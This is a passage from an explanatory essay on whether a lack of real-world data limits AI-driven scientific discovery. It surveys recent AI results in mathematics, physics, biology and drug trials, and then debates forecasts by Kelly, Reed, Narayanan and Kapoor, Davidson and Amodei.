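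The same method applies to facts in training text. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once, and the monofact rate, μ, is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2024 that a well-calibrated model must produce false statements at a rate of at least roughly μ. Calibrated here means that, within groups of statements the model treats as equally likely, its probabilities match the true frequencies on average. They assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model has almost no chance of discovering anything under this assumption.

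Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. They prove that the expected share of a model's statements that are discoveries lies approximately between

α(1 − ρ)(μ − *c*) and β(μ + *c*)

Here *c* is the calibration error, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier and are almost certainly false. For example, if μ is 20%, α is 10%, β is 50%, ρ is 50% and calibration is perfect, between 1% and 10% of the model's statements should be discoveries. The exact formulas also include small terms for chance variation.

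Some of the discoveries a model proposes at the frontier of knowledge will be false. If half the proposals are true, there is one false proposal for each real discovery, and if a tenth are true, there are nine.

The theorem assumes that every document contains one statement and that every statement is true, which no real collection of scientific text satisfies. The calibration condition matters more for discovery. The bound applies to a model that generates text freely, in proportion to how often things occur in its training text. If someone asks the model only for ideas that are not in that text, all of its statements may be new, whereas calibration requires that only 20% be new. The calibration error would then be at least 80 percentage points, which raises the upper bound to β whatever the monofact rate.

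The bound also limits the share of statements that are discoveries, but not the number of discoveries. If a model's proposals are easy to check and 1% are right, 1,000 of them should yield about ten correct ones, though some may be duplicates.

The experiments are more informative than the bound. In one, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models on entries from the November 2024 version of a materials database, then tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share whose combination of elements appeared only once. The models recovered more of the later formulas when this share was higher. The same relationship held when the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

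A high monofact rate usually means a more varied dataset, and that variety could explain the result. The researchers therefore compared sets of 10,000 examples that all covered 5,000 combinations of elements. In one set, every combination appeared twice. In another, 4,000 appeared once and 1,000 appeared six times. The model still recovered more formulas with more monofacts, so the number of different combinations did not fully explain the result.

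"Discovery" has a modest meaning in these tests. The prompt for each material named its elements and described its crystal structure but not its composition, so the model mainly had to find the right proportions. It succeeded if its formula matched one that other people had since added to the database. This shows that a model can predict some facts from after its training cutoff, but finding a compound's proportions is much closer to filling a gap in existing data than to proposing a new theory such as general relativity.

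More reasoning at test time produced more correct formulas, but models trained with more monofacts kept their advantage at every level of reasoning. A model trained only on the DNA task recovered far fewer materials than one trained on materials. Allowing 16 attempts per problem also helped substantially. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers matched the known target, but a laboratory looking for an unknown material would have to find out which answer, if any, was right.

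## What has limited the discoveries AI has made so far?

A model can propose a compound's formula without any new measurement, but someone has to make the compound to show that it exists. The discoveries made with AI so far also differ in how much observation they require, from none for a mathematical proof to years for a new drug. If missing data is a serious limit, AI should have made much more progress on proofs than on drugs.

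### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, largely produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the model relied only on its training, the statement of each problem and computing time, which averaged the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro per result.

The most celebrated result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of interest have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing region at each edge of the strip between 0 and 1. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the new proof excludes every real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, every one below 1/8.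 The number of primes below *x* then differs from the standard estimate by at most about *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to about √*x*. For *x* = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, the two limits are 10²¹ and 10¹².

An AI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by combining published ideas that nobody had put together before. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques the model used, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Experts had expected such a proof to need new concepts.

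About 156 of the 372 main results (42%) came with a complete, computer-checkable proof in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same share on 29 November, which suggests that formal checking had made little progress in nearly two months. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among those without Lean proofs.

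No one seems to have counted the results that mathematicians have verified by reading them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that seven were relevant and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the release as a whole. The risk of a mismatch is small for the zeta result, whose statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. It is less clear for OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the accompanying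 paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean version contains a solution.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof a day later, using several independent checking programs. Mathematicians will probably spend months studying how the proof works, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

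Missing observations cannot explain AI's failures in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 9% of them. The model may have solved more, since the company left out results it considered insignificant, but the problems it didn't solve presumably needed better reasoning or more computing. Human attention has also become a limit. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

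AI's record of discovery has also changed quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their AI systems had solved nine Erdős problems that had no known solution, with proofs checked in Lean.

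### Theoretical physics

Physicists can also make discoveries without new data by working out what an accepted theory implies. One recent example concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force and hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called an amplitude. Many had presumed that a certain class of gluon amplitudes, in which one gluon spins the opposite way from all the others, was always zero. Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and David Skinner disagreed. They had calculated examples with up to six gluons but could not simplify the extremely complicated expressions that resulted.

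Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that the physicists brought the problem to OpenAI in early 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple formula, and a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, which they released in February. The result applies in a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time, or with momenta that are complex numbers, so no collider can test it directly.

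The physicists supplied the question, the worked examples and the suspicion that the usual view was wrong, and the AI systems then found the pattern and produced the proof. Strominger had also chosen a problem he could state clearly. He told the Gazette that his team might have found the trick the next day or never.

In November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran made a more ambitious claim in an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the preprint describes gravity in empty space and claims finite answers for calculations that normally give infinity. It also claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for black hole entropy. Other physicists disagree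 about its worth. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt.

A theoretical physicist writing in Science 2.0 objects to all claims of this kind because a consistent theory may describe a universe other than ours, and only experiments can determine which theory is true. String theory and loop quantum gravity are both highly developed, but no experiment has yet favoured either, and a new candidate that fits existing data would be in the same position.

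This objection applies well to the preprint's two main successes. Any successor to Einstein's equations must at least recover them, and the entropy formula was already available to both Chandrasekaran and the model. Nobody has tested that formula on a real black hole. A black hole with the mass of the Sun should glow at about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and the radiation that fills space is over 40 million times warmer.

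Minimal SU(5) is a consistent theory of particle physics that failed when tested. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed it in 1974 to unite three of the four known forces. It predicts that protons occasionally decay, but when physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water in an Ohio salt mine in the early 1980s, they did not see the predicted decays. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of theories that complete the standard model of particle physics. Woit writes in his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that he suspects the claim refers to minimal SU(5). A proof that the theory is mathematically sound would not make its predictions agree with the experiment.

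Existing instruments can sometimes test more than their builders planned. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had travelled for about seven billion years. One very energetic photon arrived within a second of the start of the burst, which was strong evidence against the simplest theories in which quantum gravity slows such photons. An AI system that understood the rival theories well might find similar tests in data that astronomers already have. If the theories predict the same readings for every observation made so far, physicists will need new kinds of observations to distinguish them.

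### Protein structures and enzymes

Biology has far fewer exact rules to reason from, so its best-known AI success depended on a large number of earlier measurements. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, which researchers had been building since 1971. The archive's managers estimate that determining a structure costs about $100,000, so determining them all again would cost around $17 billion.

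AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. Biologists had collected these by sequencing DNA, and they show which variants of each protein survived natural selection. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so amino acids that tend to change together are likely to be close to each other, even if they are far apart in the chain. DeepMind reported that accuracy fell substantially when the model had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

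Testing AlphaFold also required new measurements. In the CASP competition, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's predictions were typically about as accurate as the experiments. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times the number of structures in the Protein Data Bank.

AlphaFold was trained on protein structures collected over fifty years. A much smaller archive might have been enough, at least for someone who already knew the right design. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold, an open copy of the model, on smaller sets of structures. With 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, it was almost as accurate. It also performed surprisingly well when they removed most examples of certain common shapes. But DeepMind's researchers had the full archive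 while developing the design, and OpenFold's smaller training sets still came with the sequences of related proteins.

Fewer measurements can also be enough when researchers make them for a specific purpose. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT tested whether 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and about 5% did. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to rank thousands of other molecules. They then tested the 99 top-ranked molecules, and 51 stopped growth. One was halicin, which killed bacteria in a different way from most antibiotics. The two success rates are only roughly comparable because the molecules came from different collections. Even so, the network clearly reduced the number of tests needed, although it did not eliminate them.

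AI's contribution to a more recent discovery is harder to judge. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group had given Claude at least some of the relevant evidence. Claude may still have found something in that evidence that the group had missed, but the case would not show that an AI system can make a biological discovery without people gathering evidence first.

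### Experiments that AI systems direct

In a closed-loop experiment, the system chooses each trial using the results of earlier ones. The largest such experiment with a language model so far is probably one that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026. GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by mixing the contents of broken-up cells with other chemicals, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them.

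At Yale, Logan Wright and colleagues have Claude control the laser pulses and collect the data in an experiment on rubidium atoms. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that a night of this can produce as much as a week of human work, but does not give the number of trials. In an older example in the table, which did not use a language model, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool searched for catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water.

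| Experiment | Trials | Reported gain | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo, 2026 | About 36,000 recipes in six rounds | Cost per gram of protein 40% lower, at $422 instead of $698 | Preparing and loading chemicals, improving the laboratory procedures |
| Claude at Yale, 2026 | No figure given | A week's work in one night | Building the apparatus and putting it under computer control |
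| Liverpool robot, 2020 | 688 in eight days | A catalyst six times as active as the first mixtures | Choosing the ingredients and setting up the laboratory |

The number of possible recipes is much larger than even Ginkgo's laboratory could test. With 20 ingredients at three concentrations each, there would be

3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion recipes

and 36,000 trials would cover about 0.001% of them. The choice of trials therefore matters, and GPT-5 could draw on published papers as well as earlier results. The study did not settle how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices and how much from running so many tests. It also measured the gain on one easily detected fluorescent protein, so the recipe may work less well for others.

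In all three experiments, people had already decided what to measure, and each result came back quickly. The systems searched for better settings of known variables. None could have detected an effect that its instruments did not record. Wright expects AI-run experiments to stay within constrained domains for now, although he thinks an AI system will soon design an experiment that people cannot understand.

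### Drug trials

Experiments on patients are much slower. Rentosertib, which treats a disease that scars the lungs, is among the most advanced drugs for which AI helped choose both the biological target and the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to go from the target to a molecule ready for safety studies. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But these two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Showing that the drug works will take larger and longer trials.

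The number of patients depends mainly on how large the effect is and how much patients vary. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of dying within a year from 10% to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 patients

The researchers must then follow them for a year. A better reasoner could reduce these numbers by finding patients who are more likely to benefit, or an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts survival. But we can know that the sign is reliable only if somebody has already compared it with what happened to patients.

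Moderna's Covid vaccine shows that design can account for very little of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. The company settled the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome, so a faster designer could have saved at most two days. Moderna could move this quickly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. The vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States 11 months later. The final trial involved about 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch Covid. The main analysis included 196 volunteers who had caught it, 11 of whom had received the vaccine.

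AI may do more good by reducing the number of drugs that fail. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results up to the end of 2023 for molecules discovered with AI. In the first phase, which mostly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, better than the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but the difference is what one would expect if developers had plenty of data on how molecules behave and much less on what causes disease in people.

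### New instruments and old data

In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics examined over 750 major scientific discoveries, including all those that had won a Nobel Prize. He found that 6% of discoveries since 1900 involved no observation and 23% involved no experiment. All of them used sophisticated methods or instruments, such as X-ray techniques, particle accelerators or statistics. In a later book, *The Motor of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that new tools set off new discoveries.

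Many discoveries followed quickly from a new instrument. Galileo found four moons of Jupiter in January 1610, little more than a year after the first telescopes appeared. The astronomer Martin Harwit argued in *Cosmic Discovery* (1981) that most new kinds of object in the sky were found soon after astronomers acquired a new way of observing. Sometimes the theory came first and only the instrument was missing, as with the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists first detected them in 2015, with instruments that could measure a change in length much smaller than a proton.

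Krauss's figures are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. He counts statistical methods as tools, and a computer can apply those to old data. A discovery that used an instrument may also have relied on readings that had been available for years. To find out how much could be achieved by better reasoning, one would need to know how long the necessary data had existed before each discovery.

Some discoveries came from data that had existed for years. Duncan Lorimer and colleagues discovered the first fast radio burst in 2007, in recordings that an Australian telescope had made in 2001. These bursts last a few thousandths of a second and come from distant galaxies. In 2017, Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on signals from NASA's Kepler telescope, and it found an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90 in data that astronomers had already searched.

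Don Swanson, an information scientist, made a medical discovery by reading. He read in some papers that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and in others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. In 1986 Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and in a small trial published in 1989 it helped some patients.

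A language model that has read all the medical literature is well placed to find connections like Swanson's, and there may be many of them. Such findings still need checking. Many astronomers doubted that Lorimer's burst was real until another survey found four more bursts in 2013, and Swanson's idea remained a guess until doctors tried it on patients.

### Successes without a count of failures

Published discoveries are a selected sample, because companies have far more reason to announce the problems their models solved than to describe the others. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which its model failed, which would show much more clearly what limits it. Some mathematicians have already reported how many problems they tried. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that four mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve,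 a system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them.

Selection matters even more when nobody can prove the answer. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 wrong theories, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching some observation by accident. The chance that at least one matches is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an AI system's developers publish only the theory that matched, the match looks impressive. The history of instruments has the same weakness, since lists of great discoveries leave out the new instruments that revealed nothing and the old data that people searched without success.

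The comparison between fields is also somewhat unfair, because a model can attempt thousands of mathematical problems in weeks and developers can train it on computer-checked proofs. Mathematics would probably be ahead even if biologists had all the data they wanted. Some successes also take time to confirm. A drug designed with a model released in early 2026 could not have finished its trials by the end of that year, however good it was.

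The physicist in Science 2.0 proposes a stricter test for theories. An AI system would predict a new phenomenon, with numbers and margins of error, and its developers would publish the prediction before anyone had the data. Independent experimenters would then make the measurement.

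## Would real-world data hold back far more capable systems?

Current AI systems still fail at many problems even when they have all the needed data. A system that reasoned far better might need fewer measurements or find quicker ways to make them. People who have thought about such systems disagree about how much this would help, and their forecasts range from months to decades.

### Thought without experiment

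Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism* (2008) that superhuman intelligence would help much less than many people expect. He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by email and has the parts for a molecular machine two days later. Kelly says this scenario confuses intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem will solve it.

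Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Somebody must run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A fast simulation doesn't avoid the wait, because researchers still have to check it against the real cell. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts, however, that AI will speed up science and generate questions no human would ask.

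The claim about physicists is too strong, since Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without new observations. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives other cases where people had what they needed but missed the idea. For example, the Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. The reply also argues that a better mind could run experiments faster, run more of them at once and choose them better, so that ten experiments might yield as much as a thousand.

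Its evidence that small amounts of data can be enough is weaker. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits. But picking one face out of 5,000 familiar ones takes only about 12 bits, and the participants could name Napoleon only because they had already seen other pictures of him. A researcher facing an unknown disease does not have such a strong prior.

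### Practice and the market

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, makes a similar argument about skills in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He imagines AI systems that automate AI research inside a data centre, with little contact with the rest of the economy. He expects them to improve on their own tests without becoming much better at anything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

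Reed begins by observing that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Developers now add many abilities one at a time by building practice environments. At one company, Mechanize, an engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct a single failure.

For most tasks, he argues, AI systems have nothing to practise on. The internet contains huge numbers of computer programs, which are programmers' actual work, but it mostly contains only descriptions of how people negotiate deals or run companies. Learning from those descriptions is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency would not help, because even a system that learned a thousand times more from each example would learn nothing if it had no examples.

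Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because researchers in the data centre could not tell whether success in a simulation meant success in the real world. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some data also do not exist until people act. Whether customers want a new product depends on choices they have not yet made, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

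The claim that there is often no relevant data is an exaggeration. Language models learned a rough map of the world from scattered remarks, and accounts of negotiations must contain some information about how to negotiate. Reed himself thinks current AI could help people design better drones, but he doubts that it could design one alone, without advice from soldiers and without seeing prototypes crash.

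His point about markets is sound, but the contact needed can be small. Offering a product to 400 randomly chosen people in a trial sale measures what share will buy it, to within about five percentage points. However, it would take three years to learn whether they still want the product by then.

### Self-driving cars

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Narayanan says in one of his slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI now needs to "learn by doing". In their view, safety limits how fast this can happen. Their main example, as summarised in Transformer, is self-driving cars. Developers improved the cars through repeated cycles of practice, somewhat as AlphaZero improved at chess, but it took decades instead of hours because each cycle had to be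 safe and practical on real roads.

Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. They also cite hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in use. A 2021 University of Michigan study found that one widely used sepsis model had missed two-thirds of cases. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan does not expect self-improving AI to be an exception to this slow pattern.

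Part of the delay in self-driving would affect even a perfect learner. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new system is no more deadly, its cars would have to drive without a death for about

3 / (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take over 11 years. Ten thousand cars would take six weeks, but few people would want that many unproven cars on the road.

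Developers can get evidence sooner by counting less serious crashes, which are more common. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 220 million miles and had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes in the areas where they operate.

It is unclear how much of the delay in self-driving cars came from safety. Google began its project in 2009, when neural networks were much worse at recognising pedestrians, so part of the delay was a wait for better algorithms. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent many years seeing and moving, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

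### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought agrees that today's algorithms would need far too much data to learn every job. He expects AI systems to invent better ones during a "software intelligence explosion", which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes as accelerating progress from AI that improves AI algorithms, without additional hardware. His argument has four steps:

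1. **The explosion needs little new data.** Better software achieves the same ability with less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.
2. **It produces an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do.** This could come from better training methods, from learning on the job without retraining, from synthetic data or from an entirely new approach.
3. **The algorithm also works outside the data centre.** As chess and Go showed, learning algorithms transfer better than trained models do. Researchers developed the transformer network for text, for example, and now use it for images and robots.
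4. **People quickly supply the remaining data.** For each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which gives

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years of experience

Davidson rounds this to 300 years. In competitive industries, he guesses, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

He grants that data could cause several delays. Before the explosion, a shortage of data could significantly hold up the automation of AI research. Once the explosion begins, AI systems will invent techniques that no human textbook or program covers, so they will have to produce their own teaching material. They will also run out of experts to copy. Data that shows superhuman skill has to be made from scratch, which is harder than recording what people already do.

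An example in the notes to Forethought's newsletter edition shows why he thinks progress would still accelerate:

| Step | Without data delays | With data delays |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level to somewhat superhuman AI | 4 months | 6 months |
| Somewhat superhuman AI to superintelligence | 1 month | 1.5 months |

The whole process takes 50% longer, but the later step is still four times faster than the earlier one. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. This guess excludes the time needed to automate AI research beforehand or to learn other jobs afterwards.

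The example assumes that missing data slow both steps by the same proportion. With these numbers, if the earlier step still took six months, the delays would have to make the later one six times as long to stop the acceleration. But if the steps would have taken four months and three without delays, slowing the later step by a slightly larger proportion would be enough. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could plausibly prevent the explosion, since some improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs.

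### Does efficient learning carry over?

Davidson's examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but they don't show that it needs little data there. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, but it played many millions of practice games of each. Transformers can control robots, but developers train them on thousands of hours of robot recordings. A learner needs little data when its prior suits the problem, but a prior that suits programming may suit plumbing less well.

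Both sides cite evolution. Davidson notes that it shaped human learning for hunting on the savannah and made no attempt to make it useful for string theory. Reed, responding to the general idea of a perfect learning algorithm, points out that evolution could test its designs on a varied set of real problems, whereas researchers in a data centre could not. Both are right about the history, but human learning developed in the physical world and transferred to abstract work, and Davidson needs transfer in the other direction.

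To check for this, he proposes that researchers develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft or government computer systems, and on a few physical ones. Success across these tasks would be good evidence. The digital tests would still be easier in one respect, because a program can record every action exactly and start again after a mistake, whereas a broken glass cannot be restored.

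The improvement needed is very large. Davidson estimates that language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. The largest measured gain in data efficiency described earlier was about thirteenfold, on a small collection of text. The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models, though, because a trainee accountant has already spent 20 years learning other things. For a new job, the relevant measure is how much extra practice a trained model needs.

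The argument may also be circular. One reader of the newsletter suggested that an explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. Judging which ideas are promising in a fast-changing field requires learning from few examples, so the explosion may depend on the efficiency it is supposed to produce. Davidson expects AI systems to make up for this weakness at first through speed, numbers and constant checking, while people do the parts of the work with the least data. This is plausible, but nobody has tested whether those advantages would be enough.

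### Learning jobs that people already do

If someone did find an efficient algorithm, the data for most existing jobs would be obtainable, because people do those jobs every day. The US government's occupational database lists roughly 1,000 occupations. Recording 1,000 people in each, or a million people in total, would cost about $10 billion if each were paid $10,000. According to Transformer, AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

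The 333 years of experience would differ from one very long career. A problem that a worker meets once in ten years would appear about 33 times. One that occurs once in 1,000 working years would have only about a 28% chance of appearing, and such problems can matter a great deal in medicine or aviation. The recordings also would not show any two-year project from start to finish, or whether a decision made in the final week turned out well. Cameras also don't capture how hard a worker grips a tool or why she chose it.

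Reed told Transformer that data collection would take much longer than the recording itself. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he thinks developers would need months of recordings to begin. He expects their first attempt to fail, after which they would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such problems would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says that there are too few experts to help and that recordings of them at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

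Davidson assumes that his learner learns as people do, so it could use messy recordings. Reed's estimate for TSMC is probably too long if that assumption is right, but four months is far too short if it is wrong.

Companies may also refuse to hand over the data, which Davidson considers a bigger uncertainty than how long recording would take. In his example, three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, and the third company takes $4 of it because everyone needs the data it has kept. Each company therefore has a reason to hold out. The two that sold would share the remaining $1, although together they earned $2 before.

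He thinks exclusive contracts can solve much of this problem. An AI developer would train a model on one company's data and let only that company use it. Learning would be slower without pooled data, but once one company had such a model, its competitors would find it hard to do without one. This competitive pressure would be weaker in public services and heavily regulated fields.

### Finding out what nobody knows

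Recording every cancer specialist for four months could teach a system to do a specialist's work, but the recordings would not contain a cure that no specialist knows. Kelly's argument applies much more strongly to discovery than to automating existing work. Davidson's essay is about automation, so it does little to counter Kelly on discovery.

A fuller answer comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work 10 to 100 times faster than people and direct experiments in real laboratories. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that missing data would leave them with little to add. Instead he asks how much extra intelligence helps with each task, and lists five things that limit it:

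| Limit | Example | What better reasoning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Choose fewer experiments, run them side by side, find faster methods |
| Need for data | Too little accelerator data to choose between theories in particle physics | Design and build better instruments sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting each other | Very little |
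| Human constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trials, or make some of them unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Chaos limits prediction because small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

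Some biological delays that look fixed can be shortened. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty points out that many laboratory procedures involve growing *E. coli* bacteria, which divide about every 20 minutes. Growing a billion of them from one cell takes 30 doublings, or 10 hours. A salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes would take under five hours, while human cells, which divide about once a day, would take a month. McCarty also expects cheaper DNA to allow many more experiments. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020.

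He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project was failing. The cause was a chemical that was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot that could not see the oily residue on the liquid might have repeated the experiment indefinitely, however well it reasoned about the results it recorded.

Amodei predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. Suppose a project now takes ten years, four of them spent waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. If AI makes everything else 100 times faster, the project still takes

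4 + 6/100 = 4.06 years

which is only about 2.5 times faster. For a tenfold acceleration, the waiting would have to be no more than about 11 months of the original ten years. The forecast therefore depends on shortening the waits as well as the thinking.

Amodei expects new methods to ease the limits set by real-world data. He argues that over half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering cells, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. He says it had been known since the 1980s, but biologists took another 25 years to adapt it for editing genes.

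Better reasoning could have saved only some of those years. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005, several groups compared the stretches between the repeats with DNA databases and found that these stretches matched viruses. A better reasoner might have noticed this as soon as the viral sequences were available. But biologists still had to sequence the viruses, show in 2007 that the system protects bacteria, and work out by experiment how to aim it at a chosen gene.

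### Waiting for people to age

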